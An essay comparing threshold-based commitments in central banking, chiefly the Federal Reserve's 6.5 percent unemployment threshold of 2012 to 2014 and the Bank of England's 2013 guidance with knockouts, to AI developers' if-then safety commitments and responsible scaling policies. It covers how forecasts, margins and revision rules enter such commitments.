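# State-contingent commitments outside AI: how their thresholds fared and what that suggests for AI commitments

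## What a state-contingent commitment is and where a forecast can enter it

A state-contingent commitment is a promise to act, or to refrain from acting, when a stated condition of the world holds. For example, a town might promise to close its flood gate when the river reaches four metres. A date-based commitment ties the promise to the calendar instead, as when the town promises to close the gate on 1 November each year. Central banks, nuclear regulators, stock exchanges and health authorities have all made state-contingent commitments. Since 2023, several AI companies have also made them, promising stronger safeguards once a model shows a given dangerous ability.

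In December 2012, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, replaced a date with a set of conditions in its guidance on interest rates. It had already cut its main rate almost to zero and wanted households and businesses to believe that the rate would stay there. According to the New York Fed, one of its regional banks, it first described only in words the kind of economy that would warrant such a rate, and then named a date. In September 2012, the committee that sets the rate expected to keep it exceptionally low at least through mid-2015, according to *Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference* (2012). Under the December conditions, the low rate would be appropriate at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, the committee projected inflation one to two years ahead at no more than 2.5 percent, and longer-term inflation expectations remained steady (Federal Reserve, 2012).

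The two forms have different effects when the economy changes unexpectedly. *Threshold-based forward guidance*, by Boneva, Harrison and Waldron, models a central bank that promises to hold its rate at zero in a way that keeps inflation, or some other variable, from breaching a threshold. In the model, further bad shocks make people expect the breach later, so they expect low rates for longer under the same promise, and the economy gets extra stimulus without a new announcement. The San Francisco Fed gave much the same reason for the Federal Reserve's numerical thresholds, which the committee hoped would let markets adjust their expectations automatically as conditions changed.

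The committee still needed a forecast to connect its old promise to the new one. It described its thresholds as consistent with the earlier date, a claim that depended on a prediction of when unemployment would fall to 6.5 percent. In September 2012, most officials projected that unemployment would be between 6.0 and 6.8 percent at the end of 2015. By December 2013, they expected it to be in that range about a year sooner. That change made the date outdated, but the committee could keep the 6.5 percent threshold without recalculating when the economy would reach it.

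### Thresholds and triggers

A threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which a commitment changes what its maker must do, though crossing it may only prompt a decision about whether to act. A trigger is a threshold whose crossing sets off the action without further judgement. Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, insisted on the difference in *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013). Once unemployment fell past 6.5 percent, the committee would consider whether the broader economy justified a higher rate, and it might well decide against one. The Bank of England attached the same caution to the 7 percent unemployment figure it adopted in 2013, as Economics Online's *Forward guidance* notes. A threshold that isn't a trigger leaves some of the judgement for the day of the crossing, when there is more information but also more temptation, instead of settling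 everything when the number is chosen.

Some statements that look like promises are institutions' predictions of their own behavior. *Forward Guidance and the State of the Economy*, by Keen, Richter and Throckmorton, separates the two using terms from earlier work by Campbell and colleagues. "Delphic" guidance is a central bank's forecast of its own policy, given its economic projections and its usual rule for setting rates. "Odyssean" guidance is a commitment to set a future rate below the one that rule implies. In December 2012, the Federal Open Market Committee wrote that it "currently anticipates" a low rate, which reads as closer to Delphic guidance.

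### The five working parts

A state-contingent commitment has five parts: the quantity measured, the level that triggers the action, the action, the time allowed for it, and the rule for revising or leaving the commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an AI example detailed enough to compare with the Federal Reserve's. It concerns a model that could replace a human expert in advising someone on chemical or biological weapons. The person being advised has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

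| Part | Federal Reserve, December 2012 | Karnofsky's AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Unemployment, alongside two conditions on inflation | The pupil's chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon with the model's advice |
| Level | 6.5 percent | A "substantial" chance, for instance above 10 percent |
| Action | Consider raising the interest rate | Deploy the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice; store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain it |
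| Time allowed | None stated | None: a developer without the safeguards may neither deploy nor store the model |
| Revising or leaving | The committee may weigh other information | Possible escape clause if a developer outside the commitment nears more capable models |

The level in the right-hand column is a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability in an AI model at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Nobody can directly measure whether a model has reached it. Karnofsky's ideal test would give novices the model and see whether they produced and released a weapon more often than a control group did. Developers instead measure stand-in variables, most often the model's answers to biology and chemistry questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions would probably make a poor adviser, but a model that passes them may or may not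 make a good one. Anthropic (2026), an AI company with such a policy, reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these tests do not establish that the risk is high.

Time is the part that drafters most easily leave out. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Limits correspond to the quantity and the level, protections and response together make up the action, and accountability includes how a company changes its policy. No component is devoted to time, which METR addresses only indirectly, by asking that evaluations catch early warning signs promptly and that developers be prepared to pause if they cannot improve their protections quickly.

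People disagree most about the rule for revising a commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains why he led Anthropic's rewriting of its policy, arguing that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its makers anticipated the future well enough, but harder to do the right thing if they did not. A reader commented that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. The reader seems right about what "commitment" means, but Karnofsky's argument is about whether anyone should want one. It depends on a broad kind of forecast, about whether the drafters can foresee the circumstances in which their promise will apply.

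### Two kinds of prediction

A forecast of arrival is a prediction of when, or how fast, the measured quantity will reach the threshold, such as "the river will reach four metres by Thursday night". A model of consequences is a claim about what happens once the quantity passes a given value, such as "above five metres the water enters the houses". People who favour thresholds claim to remove the need for a forecast of arrival. The town can agree on its flood gate without knowing whether the next flood will come on Thursday or in ten years. But it still needs a model of consequences to have a reason to prefer five metres to six.

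The model of consequences can sometimes be tested long before the threshold is reached. Karnofsky describes an experiment in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model. Some participants can message the expert while they attempt laboratory tasks, and a control group cannot. If the expert's advice made little difference, the case for the threshold would weaken, regardless of how fast people expected AI to progress.

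A state-contingent commitment can still depend on a forecast after its drafters have removed any prediction of when the threshold will be reached. The threshold may itself apply to a forecast. The Federal Reserve's inflation condition concerned projected inflation, and the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, promised stronger security if models reached "(or are forecasted to reach)" a high level of risk. A company may also need a forecast to prepare. Good security for a model takes a long time to build, so a developer that starts on the day its model crosses the threshold will have to stop and wait. Karnofsky counts it as a benefit that companies can plan from their own predictions, for example by expecting a capability in "N years" and staffing their teams to match. Even when the commitment contains no date, the company needs a rough one to meet it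 without too much disruption.

### The margin

Forecasts also enter through the number. A margin is the gap between the threshold and the point where harm begins, and it has to cover measurement error, growth between measurements and the time that a response takes:

threshold = harm level − (fastest expected rise × (measurement interval + response time)) − measurement error

In an example with invented numbers for the flood gate, harm begins when the river reaches 5.0 m. The fastest expected rise is 0.3 m an hour, the keeper reads the gauge once an hour, the gate takes 2 hours to close, and the gauge may be wrong by 0.1 m. The threshold is then 5.0 − 0.3 × (1 + 2) − 0.1 = 4.0 m, and the gate must start closing when the keeper reads that level or higher.

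The worst case shows why each term is needed. The river stands at 4.1 m, but the gauge reads 0.1 m low and shows just under 4.0 m, so the keeper does nothing. An hour later the river is at 4.4 m and the keeper starts closing the gate. The gate takes two hours to close, and in that time the river rises another 0.6 m, to 5.0 m.

The figure of 0.3 m an hour is itself a forecast, presumably based on past floods. A heavier storm, or new paving upstream, could raise the rate to 0.5 m an hour. With the threshold still at 4.0 m, the same sequence of events would then end with the water at 5.6 m, and the town would have needed a threshold of 3.4 m to be safe. So a promise to close the gate at 4.0 m depends on a prediction of how fast the river will rise, even though it mentions no date. If that prediction is wrong, it can lead to damage even when everybody keeps the promise.

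Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by Karnofsky, had a similar margin. The company undertook to test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. It aimed for its tests to give early warning, with a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase. Because these are multiples, the margin is found by division, not by subtraction as with the flood gate. Dividing six by four leaves a factor of 1.5 for training to continue while the tests ran. Measuring in compute means that nobody has to predict how many months the next fourfold increase will take. Somebody still has to predict how much ability a sixfold increase brings, which is harder to estimate from past records than the behaviour of a flood.

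Most real cases are less neat than the formula, for two reasons. First, measuring can be slow as well as infrequent, in which case the duration of the test should be counted in the response time. Anthropic found that laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the level at which harm begins may be known only to within a wide range. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent significant risk and late enough to persuade governments to act. If harm at the flood gate might begin anywhere between 4.0 and 6.0 m, the formula gives a threshold anywhere between 3.0 and 5.0 m, and a better gauge or a faster gate would not narrow that range.

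### Agreement without a shared timeline

The reason to compare AI policies with older thresholds is an argument about timing. Karnofsky calls the policies if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if necessary. He argues that people can adopt one without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent, as long as they agree that certain situations would require certain safeguards. People who expect the dangerous capability soon can expect important protections soon, and people who expect it very late or never can expect to pay for little beyond the tests. METR had made a similar case in 2023, both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, but its case required the evaluations to be "sufficiently accurate".

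The argument holds for dates, but people can still disagree about speed when they set the margin. Suppose one townsman expects the river to rise by at most 0.3 m an hour and another fears it could rise by 0.5 m. They agree that harm begins at 5.0 m and that the gate should close in time, but they want different thresholds, 4.0 m and 3.4 m. The 0.6 m gap is the difference in their forecasts multiplied by the sum of the measurement interval and the response time (0.2 m an hour × 3 hours). If the keeper read the gauge every six minutes and the gate closed in half an hour, the gap would shrink to 0.12 m (0.2 × 0.6), which the two might settle easily. Frequent measurement and quick response can therefore substitute for agreement about speed. Both are scarce for AI, where a serious test can take months and a safeguard longer.

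Commitments of this form have a longer record outside AI. The Federal Reserve kept its unemployment threshold from December 2012 until 2014. The Bank of England adopted its own in August 2013, with exceptions. American nuclear regulators set limits in each reactor's licence on measured quantities such as coolant leakage, and give the operator a set number of hours to return within them or shut down. American stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 share index falls by set percentages in a day. The World Health Organization divided the approach of an influenza pandemic into numbered phases and recommended actions for each. During COVID-19, researchers used simulated epidemics to choose the number of daily hospital admissions at which a city should tighten its restrictions.

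## Choosing what to measure: the Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold, 2012 to 2014

In December 2012, the Federal Reserve wanted to know how far the economy was from maximum employment, the most jobs it can sustain without pushing up inflation. That distance can't be measured directly, so the committee that sets interest rates used the unemployment rate as a proxy, with a threshold of 6.5 percent. Unemployment then fell much faster than officials had forecast, while other signs of a weak labour market persisted. The committee dropped the threshold in March 2014, shortly before unemployment reached it.

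### Why a central bank promises low rates years ahead

A central bank usually fights a recession by cutting its short-term interest rate. The Federal Reserve had cut its rate to near zero by December 2008, and the rate was still there in spring 2014, according to the Washington Examiner's *Minutes show Fed struggled to agree on rate policy*. In *Monetary Policy in Challenging Times* (2012), Charles Evans, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, said the economy had been weak enough to justify a rate below zero, which the Fed could not set. He said the Fed could instead promise to keep the rate below its usual level for a while after the economy recovered, to make up for the cuts it could not make.

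The promise works through long-term rates, which tend to follow the average short-term rate that lenders expect. In a hypothetical five-year loan, if lenders expect the short-term rate to stay at zero for one year and then run at 3 percent for four, the average is 2.4 percent. If they expect zero for two years and 3 percent for three, the average is 1.8 percent, so the borrower gets a cheaper loan today even though the short-term rate hasn't moved. Evans stressed that this effect doesn't depend on higher inflation. He also thought a clear promise would reduce uncertainty about future rates, and so the extra return that lenders ask for bearing it.

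The central bank later has to keep rates low even when its usual rule calls for a rise, so people have to decide whether its guidance is Odyssean (a promise) or Delphic (only a forecast). By early 2012 the committee's guidance ran to late 2014, and Campbell (2012) pointed out that readers could take that date either way.

### From a date to a number

The committee also kept moving the date later. In August 2011 it expected low rates through mid-2013. It later changed that to late 2014, and in September 2012 to mid-2015. Each change could mean that the committee had become more willing to keep rates low, which should encourage people to borrow and spend, or that it expected a weaker economy, which should discourage them.

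A month after the committee named its first date, Evans (2011), in *The Fed's dual mandate responsibilities and challenges facing US monetary policy*, proposed replacing the calendar with conditions. Unemployment was then 9.1 percent. He suggested holding the rate near zero until unemployment fell to 7.5 percent or even 7 percent, as long as medium-term inflation stayed below 3 percent. He derived the numbers from a formula for the cost of missing the Federal Reserve's two goals:

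loss = (inflation − 2)² + (unemployment − 6)²

The 2 is the inflation goal. The 6 is what Evans called a conservative estimate of the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is healthy. The formula gives equal weight to misses on inflation and unemployment. Evans derived it from a version in which a squared shortfall in output counts only a quarter as much as a squared miss on inflation. According to Okun's law, a rule of thumb, output falls about two points short for each point of excess unemployment. Squaring the two gives four, and a quarter of four is one, so a squared miss on unemployment counts as much as a squared miss on inflation.

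Under this formula, 9 percent unemployment with inflation on target gives a loss of 9, the same as 5 percent inflation with unemployment at 6 percent. Evans said any central banker facing 5 percent inflation would act as if "their hair was on fire", and he wanted the same urgency about jobs. His proposed limits gave smaller losses. Inflation of 3 percent gives a loss of 1, the same as the 1 percent inflation that the United States had recently experienced. Unemployment of 7.5 percent gives a loss of 2.25, and 7 percent gives a loss of 1. He concluded that the proposal still leaned towards controlling inflation, and that a lower unemployment threshold would be reasonable.

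This calculation depends on a model of consequences, but not on when unemployment will reach 7 percent. The assumed natural rate of 6 percent is especially important. If the natural rate were 5 percent, the loss from 7 percent unemployment would be 4 instead of 1, and the case for waiting longer would be much stronger. Economists can only estimate the natural rate, and their disagreement about it came up again when the committee had to decide what to do after the 6.5 percent threshold.

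By November 2012 Evans had moved to limits of 6.5 percent for unemployment and 2.5 percent for inflation. He cited simulations with several economic models in which the committee could wait for 6.5 percent with minimal inflation risk, and said that even 6 percent looked safe in many of them. He lowered the inflation limit because 3 percent made many people anxious and the simulations suggested that a tighter limit would hardly interfere. By his 2011 formula the two new limits were equally bad, at 0.25 each, though he didn't make that argument. Three colleagues, Narayana Kocherlakota, Eric Rosengren and Janet Yellen, had also publicly supported numerical conditions.

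The committee adopted Evans's numbers two weeks later, and commentators called the result the "Evans Rule". According to Washington Monthly's *The Congressional Roots of the Fed's New Evans Rule* (2012), the Federal Reserve had never before set numerical thresholds for both unemployment and inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2012) record that most officials at the meeting favoured the change. Several thought the timing was convenient because the numbers fit the existing mid-2015 date, so the switch would go smoothly. A few preferred a description in words, as most of the committee would fifteen months later. These few officials thought words would work at least as well and worried that the public would mistake 6.5 percent for the Federal Reserve's long-run goal.

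### Three conditions, one of them a forecast

In its statement of 12 December, the Federal Reserve (2012) tied its near-zero interest rate to unemployment above 6.5 percent, projected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent one to two years ahead, and "well anchored" longer-term inflation expectations. The guidance applied only while all three conditions held. If any of them failed, the committee could raise the rate the next day or leave it near zero for years. The words "at least" made 6.5 percent a limit on how early the committee would act, with no indication of how late it might. The committee also reserved the right to consider other measures of the labour market, inflation and financial conditions when deciding how long to keep policy loose.

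Some of the conditions were much easier for an outsider to check than others. Government statisticians publish the unemployment rate every month. Projected inflation depends on whose projection is used, and the committee didn't specify one. The condition on expectations had no numerical threshold.

Evans had argued for using a forecast of inflation. A forecast-based limit would keep the committee from reacting to a temporary jump in energy prices and would pick up rising costs before they showed in the inflation figures. The San Francisco Fed's *Recently the Federal Open Market Committee adopted numerical thresholds* (2013) adds that monetary policy takes a long time to affect the economy, so the committee has to look ahead. But a central bank that underpredicts inflation can meet its own condition while inflation runs too high. That risk was remote in 2012, when no official projected inflation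 above 2.2 percent in any year through 2015, and Evans had expected unemployment to reach its limit well before inflation did. The choice between forecast and realised inflation mattered more later, and in 2020 the Federal Reserve chose to wait for realised inflation.

The lag also explains why the committee set the 6.5 percent threshold so far above its goal. In March 2013, officials' central estimates of longer-run unemployment ran from 5.2 to 6.0 percent, 0.5 to 1.3 points below the threshold. The San Francisco Fed describes this gap as an allowance for the time policy takes to work. The size of the gap depended on the true longer-run rate, which nobody knew more precisely than to within about a point.

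The committee said the thresholds matched the date in its earlier guidance because it did not want to seem to change its policy on the day it changed its wording. Only that claim required a forecast of when the thresholds would be reached.

### The forecast and the outcome

Four times a year, each governor of the Federal Reserve and each president of its 12 regional banks makes projections. In December 2012, 19 officials did so. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2012) gives the full range of their answers and the central tendency, which leaves out the three highest and three lowest. The table compares these with the projections of March 2013 and what followed. The unemployment projections are averages for the last three months of each year.

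| | Central projection, December 2012 | Full range, December 2012 | Central projection, March 2013 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, late 2013 | 7.4 to 7.7 percent | 6.9 to 7.8 percent | 7.3 to 7.5 percent | 7.0 percent, the latest reading at the December 2013 meeting |
| Unemployment, late 2014 | 6.8 to 7.3 percent | 6.1 to 7.4 percent | 6.7 to 7.0 percent | 6.1 to 6.3 percent, as officials projected it in March 2014 |
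| Unemployment, late 2015 | 6.0 to 6.6 percent | 5.7 to 6.8 percent | 6.0 to 6.5 percent | 5.0 percent |
| First rate rise | 2015, in the view of 13 of 19 officials | 2013 to 2016 | 2015, in the view of most | December 2015 |

Unemployment was 6.7 percent when the committee met in March 2014, and it fell below 6.5 percent the following month. In December 2012, only three of the 19 officials had expected it to be 6.5 percent or lower by the end of 2014. By late 2015, unemployment was lower than any of them had projected.

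They also misjudged which way they were likely to be wrong. Thirteen of the 19 thought the risks to their unemployment forecast pointed towards a higher rate, and the other six thought the risks were balanced. That was understandable after years of disappointing recovery, and 17 of the 19 did say their forecasts were more uncertain than usual.

The officials predicted the date of the first rate rise much better. Thirteen expected it in 2015, and it came in December 2015, so the committee's old date of "at least through mid-2015" would have been correct. The threshold that replaced it went out of date in little more than a year. The old date had looked too late because unemployment was falling faster, but that assumed the committee would want to raise rates once unemployment reached about 6.5 percent, and it didn't. In this case, officials predicted roughly when they would act better than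 they predicted the unemployment rate at that time.

The projections also give some reason to doubt that a threshold brings people with different forecasts into agreement. Five officials thought the first rate rise should come in 2013 or 2014. Four of them expected unemployment to be 6.9 percent or more at the end of the year they chose, well above the threshold the committee was adopting, so they differed from the majority over policy as well as the outlook. Not all 19 officials vote, and Jeffrey Lacker cast the only vote against the statement. He opposed both the bond purchases announced that day and the committee's description of the conditions for a low rate.

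### Why unemployment fell so fast

People without a job count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which includes everyone who is employed or unemployed. The rate can therefore fall because people find work or because they stop looking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 77 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed, a rate of 7.7 percent. If 13 of them stop looking, 64 remain unemployed in a labour force of 987, and the rate falls to just under the committee's threshold of 6.5 percent with no new jobs.

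The Financial Times' *Fed debate on scrapping 6.5% jobless threshold* (2014) connects the fall to this effect, reporting that the rapid drop surprised the Federal Reserve as labour-force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, declined. Officials had known of the problem from the beginning. At the December 2012 meeting, they noted that unemployment had fallen to 7.7 percent in November partly because participation had dropped. A few suggested that some people had left the labour force because they had lost, or were about to lose, emergency unemployment benefits. The committee chose the unemployment rate anyway, with its list of "other information" as a safeguard.

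How well the unemployment rate reflected the labour market depended on why people had stopped looking for work. If they had retired, the rate was a fair guide, and the economy was closer to maximum employment than officials had expected. If they had given up because jobs were scarce, many would return once hiring improved, and the rate made the labour market look healthier than it was. At the March 2014 meeting, several officials argued that the rate hid weakness, citing low participation and the large numbers of people who had been out of work for a long time or were working part-time but wanted full-time jobs. A couple of others attributed the decline in participation mainly to an ageing population, and noted that broader measures of unemployment had fallen about as much as the standard one. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014), Janet Yellen, who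 had succeeded Bernanke as chair, said that most research predicted a downward trend in participation because of demographic change, that she also saw an effect of the weak economy, and that nobody could be sure how much each contributed.

Participation can't have been the whole explanation, because it rose slightly between December 2013 and March 2014 while the unemployment rate still fell by 0.3 points. Over the same months a broader measure, which also counts involuntary part-time workers and some people who have stopped searching, fell by more than the standard rate. Yellen said that nearly every indicator she followed was improving. Officials were also unsure how fast productivity was growing, which made it hard to tell how much economic growth would bring unemployment down. When productivity grows slowly, even a modest expansion can absorb more workers than forecasters expect, which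 may explain part of the error.

The indicators were improving at very different speeds, though. About 5 percent of the labour force was working part-time involuntarily, which Yellen considered exceptionally high for that level of unemployment. The long-term unemployed had fallen from about 45 percent of all the unemployed but were still more than a third. The hiring rate was extremely depressed. Wages were growing by about 2 percent a year, and she would have expected 3 to 4 percent in normal times. Inflation was near 1 percent, half the goal. In 2012 all these measures had pointed the same way as unemployment, so it mattered little which one the committee picked. By early 2014 the unemployment rate suggested that a rate rise was approaching, while wages and inflation suggested it was still some way off.

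Yellen still defended the choice. She said the committee had never regarded unemployment as a sufficient summary of the labour market, but that if she had to pick one indicator, it was probably as good as any. That seems right, and it suggests the problem was less which indicator the committee chose than how precise it needed that indicator to be. When unemployment was 7.7 percent and the goal was somewhere between 5.2 and 6.0, the rate could have been off by a full point as a measure of the labour market without changing the decision. At 6.5 percent, the same error could have meant that the labour market was a point and a half from the goal rather than half a point.

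### Revising the promise before the crossing

The committee made its first revision in December 2013, when the latest unemployment reading was 7.0 percent. It kept 6.5 percent as the earliest point for a rate rise, but added that the low rate would probably remain appropriate "well past the time" that unemployment fell below that level, especially if projected inflation stayed under 2 percent.

On 4 March 2014, the Committee met by videoconference to discuss how its guidance should change. The public learned of the meeting only in April, from the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*. The officials agreed that the reference to 6.5 percent unemployment was becoming outdated. Most said the numerical thresholds had been very useful while employment was far from its goal, but that the guidance should now rest on a wider set of indicators. A number of them said maximum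 employment was hard to define. Many also warned against a big change of wording, since investors' expectations were reasonably well aligned with the officials' own.

Officials proposed several alternatives. One wanted to tie the low rate to the time the labour market would take to recover fully. Another preferred projections of economic growth, which don't require an estimate of maximum employment. Others suggested promising whatever support was needed to keep inflation from staying below 2 percent.

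At the meeting on 18 and 19 March, one official wanted to keep the threshold until unemployment reached it, because removing it early might lead people to conclude that the committee meant to raise rates sooner. Another proposed new thresholds of 5.5 percent for unemployment and 2.25 percent for projected inflation. Most preferred a description in words, and the committee adopted one with a single vote against. The Federal Reserve now said it would assess progress, "both realized and expected", towards maximum employment and 2 percent inflation, using a wide range of information. It still expected to hold the rate near zero for a considerable time after its bond purchases ended, and said the new wording did not change its policy intentions.

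Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, cast the dissenting vote. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014), he gave two reasons. First, inflation had drifted down to about 1 percent, and he thought that guidance describing no purposeful steps to raise it suggested the committee was content with inflation below its target. Second, the committee hadn't given a measure of maximum employment or said how fast it wanted to get there. He argued that this would leave businesses and households unsure how much support to expect, and that their uncertainty would hold back the economy.

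He would have kept the form of the 2012 commitment but changed the numbers. Rates would stay near zero at least until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent, as long as the outlook for inflation one to two years ahead stayed below 2.25 percent, longer-term expectations remained anchored and risks to financial stability remained contained. He called the last condition an explicit escape clause. With it, the Fed would have stated in advance a reason for abandoning the promise, which the 2012 version had left to "other information".

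Yellen's explanation for dropping the numbers helps to show why a 5.5 percent threshold would have been difficult. When unemployment was above 6.5 percent, she said, the committee could easily tell that it was not close to full employment, and would not have considered raising the rate unless inflation became a serious concern. The committee could not be as confident at any lower number. In December 2012, seven of the 19 officials had put longer-run unemployment above 5.5 percent. They might have revised their estimates by 2014, but any who had not would have been promising to keep rates at zero after they thought the labour market had recovered. The 6.5 percent threshold was at least half a point above every official's estimate, and without that margin the committee would have had to rely on the inflation condition.

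Kocherlakota had a reasonable answer to that. With inflation at half the target, waiting too long would have done little harm, and his 2.25 percent limit would have let the committee notice if it had misjudged. Unemployment did fall to 5.0 percent before the committee raised the rate, so his threshold would have held until 2015 without forcing the committee to act. That is some evidence for his numbers, but an official in March 2014 could not have known it.

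The committee kept its original promise. It had said it expected to leave the rate near zero at least while unemployment was above 6.5 percent, and it left it there for about 20 months after unemployment fell below that level. Its changes to the promise in the meantime only allowed for a longer wait. The promise was also easy to keep. Yellen explained that the committee had written the thresholds with a conflict in mind, in which unemployment was still above 6.5 percent but inflation had risen slightly above 2 percent. The committee would then have had to hold rates near zero while inflation exceeded its goal. Inflation instead stayed well below 2 percent, so keeping the promise never required the committee to do anything it wouldn't have done anyway.

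### Whether the guidance worked

A promise about future rates can have an effect without ever being tested, if it changes what people expect. Femia, Friedman and Sack (2013), in *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function*, studied how financial markets responded to the committee's dates and thresholds. They asked whether investors learned from a change in the date about the economy or about the committee's reaction function, which is how it adjusts policy to a given change in conditions. They found that investors learned something important about the reaction function. For any given level of inflation, investors came to expect the committee to wait for lower unemployment before raising the rate.

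Evans had hoped for this effect, and it counts against the view that the guidance was only a forecast. But the finding concerns the guidance as a whole, including the dates, so it doesn't by itself show that a threshold worked better than a date. The paper is also preliminary and dates from November 2013, before the committee began to revise the threshold.

Campbell, Fisher and colleagues asked whether guidance improved the economy. They estimated a model of the American economy and used it to simulate 2009 through 2014 without any Odyssean guidance. In the simulation, the committee followed its pre-crisis rule as closely as it could without taking rates below zero. They found that guidance was counterproductive in the years immediately after the crisis, when the simulated economy did better than the actual one. They treat the period from late 2011, after the committee first gave a calendar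 date, separately, and their unfavourable finding doesn't extend to the thresholds. Any such result depends heavily on the model, since nobody observed the economy without the guidance.

In the summer of 2013, officials hinted that they would slow their bond purchases. Long-term interest rates jumped and mortgage rates rose, although the committee had not changed the 6.5 percent unemployment threshold in its guidance on the short-term rate. Yellen accepted that monetary policy had probably helped to set off the reaction, but thought that investors unwinding risky bets made with borrowed money had made it worse. The committee had attached no number to the bond purchases, saying only that they would continue until the outlook for the labour market improved substantially. Evans had offered his own reading, not the committee's, which included at least 200,000 new jobs a month for about six months.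 The episode is too tangled to establish that the missing number caused the turmoil, but it does show that a precise condition on one policy won't settle expectations about another.

In March 2014 Yellen said that the threshold had been effective and had helped markets understand the committee's expectations. She said the committee was replacing it because people now needed to know what would happen after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. Kocherlakota called the threshold highly effective and concluded that the committee should set another with lower numbers. They disagreed about whether a numerical threshold could still work when unemployment was close to the committee's goal.

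Critics complained that the new text answered Yellen's own question poorly. Robin Harding of the Financial Times asked her whether it contained any information, since it did not specify how the committee would trade off inflation against unemployment. She replied that the committee expected no such trade-off, with inflation low and the labour market slack, and would have revised its guidance differently if it had. That is a fair defence of the wording for 2014, but it also implies that the committee had given up the part of the guidance that would have mattered if the forecast had been wrong.

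Another reporter asked how long a "considerable time" was, and Yellen said it was probably something like six months, depending on conditions. Since she expected the bond purchases to end that autumn, investors could work out that the first rise would come around April 2015, which turned out to be about eight months too early. The Financial Times reported that her remark, together with officials' slightly higher projections for interest rates, confused the markets, though the worry had eased by early April 2014. Her answer gave people a new date to watch on the same day the committee dropped its unemployment threshold, which it had adopted in place of a date partly so that they would stop watching the calendar.

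A panel of nine outside economists met at the New York Fed nine days later. According to the New York Fed's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Advisory Panel* (2014), they were surprised that the new statement changed expectations about the path of interest rates, but not that the committee had dropped the threshold, which they thought had become less effective. They thought the wording, combined with the officials' published rate projections, had made an earlier rise seem more likely, even though the committee had explicitly said that its intentions were unchanged. This gives some support to Kocherlakota's complaint about uncertainty, at least in the short run. The panel did not propose his remedy of a lower unemployment number. Because the natural rate of unemployment was so uncertain, they advised the committee to base its guidance on inflation.

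## Adding exceptions and waiting for realised outcomes: the Bank of England in 2013 and the Federal Reserve in 2020

In August 2013, eight months after the Federal Reserve adopted its 6.5 percent threshold, the Bank of England promised not to raise interest rates until British unemployment fell to 7 percent. It also listed three exceptions that would end the promise early. It expected this to take about three years, but unemployment fell below 7 percent within about six months.

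The Federal Reserve started raising rates in 2015 partly because its officials forecast higher inflation, but the forecast proved wrong. In September 2020, they promised not to raise rates until the data showed both full employment and 2 percent inflation. Inflation reached 5 percent while they were still waiting for full employment.

### Three ways out of the promise

The Bank of England had held its main interest rate, Bank Rate, at 0.5 percent since early 2009. On 7 August 2013, the Bank of England (2013) announced that its Monetary Policy Committee did not intend to raise the rate until headline unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Until then the committee would also keep the £375 billion of assets it had bought, mostly government bonds. The promise would lapse if any of three "knockouts" occurred:

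- the committee thought it more likely than not that consumer price inflation would be 2.5 percent or higher 18 to 24 months ahead, against a target of 2 percent;
- medium-term inflation expectations were no longer "sufficiently well anchored";
- the Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, judged that monetary policy posed a significant threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means.

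A knockout is an escape clause that cancels the promise. The committee would then set the rate using its ordinary judgement, and might leave it unchanged.

The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains why the committee set the threshold between the current unemployment rate, 7.8 percent, and its staff's estimate of about 6.5 percent for the medium-term equilibrium rate, a counterpart of the natural rate. Like the Federal Reserve, the committee left a gap above the equilibrium rate so that it could start withdrawing support before unemployment reached it.

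The Bank of England rejected economic growth as the measure because statisticians revise the figures heavily. Since 1993, first estimates had shown annual growth rising above 3 percent on four occasions, and revisions removed two of them within six months. The latest data showed five such occasions, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. Unemployment figures barely change after publication, but their sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points either way was large compared with the 0.8 points between the starting rate and the threshold.

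The choice between current and forecast inflation was harder. Inflation was 2.9 percent in June 2013, so a 2.5 percent limit on current inflation would have cancelled the promise on the day the Bank made it. The committee chose a forecast, as the Federal Reserve had, partly to look past temporary price rises, but admitted that this gave only partial protection. Its inflation forecast depends on its estimate of slack in the economy. If that estimate is too high, the committee keeps rates too low and also forecasts too little inflation, so the knockout fails when it is most needed. The Bank added the second knockout, based on surveys and market prices, as a check from outside the committee. The third knockout gave the decision to a separate committee.

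### Productivity and the missed date

New Statesman (2013) reported that the Bank expected unemployment to reach 7 percent in mid-2016, while *UK guidance* (Ward, 2013), an analyst's note from the day of the announcement, put it after late 2016. The Bank of England (2014) recorded that unemployment had fallen below the threshold in February 2014, more than two years before either date.

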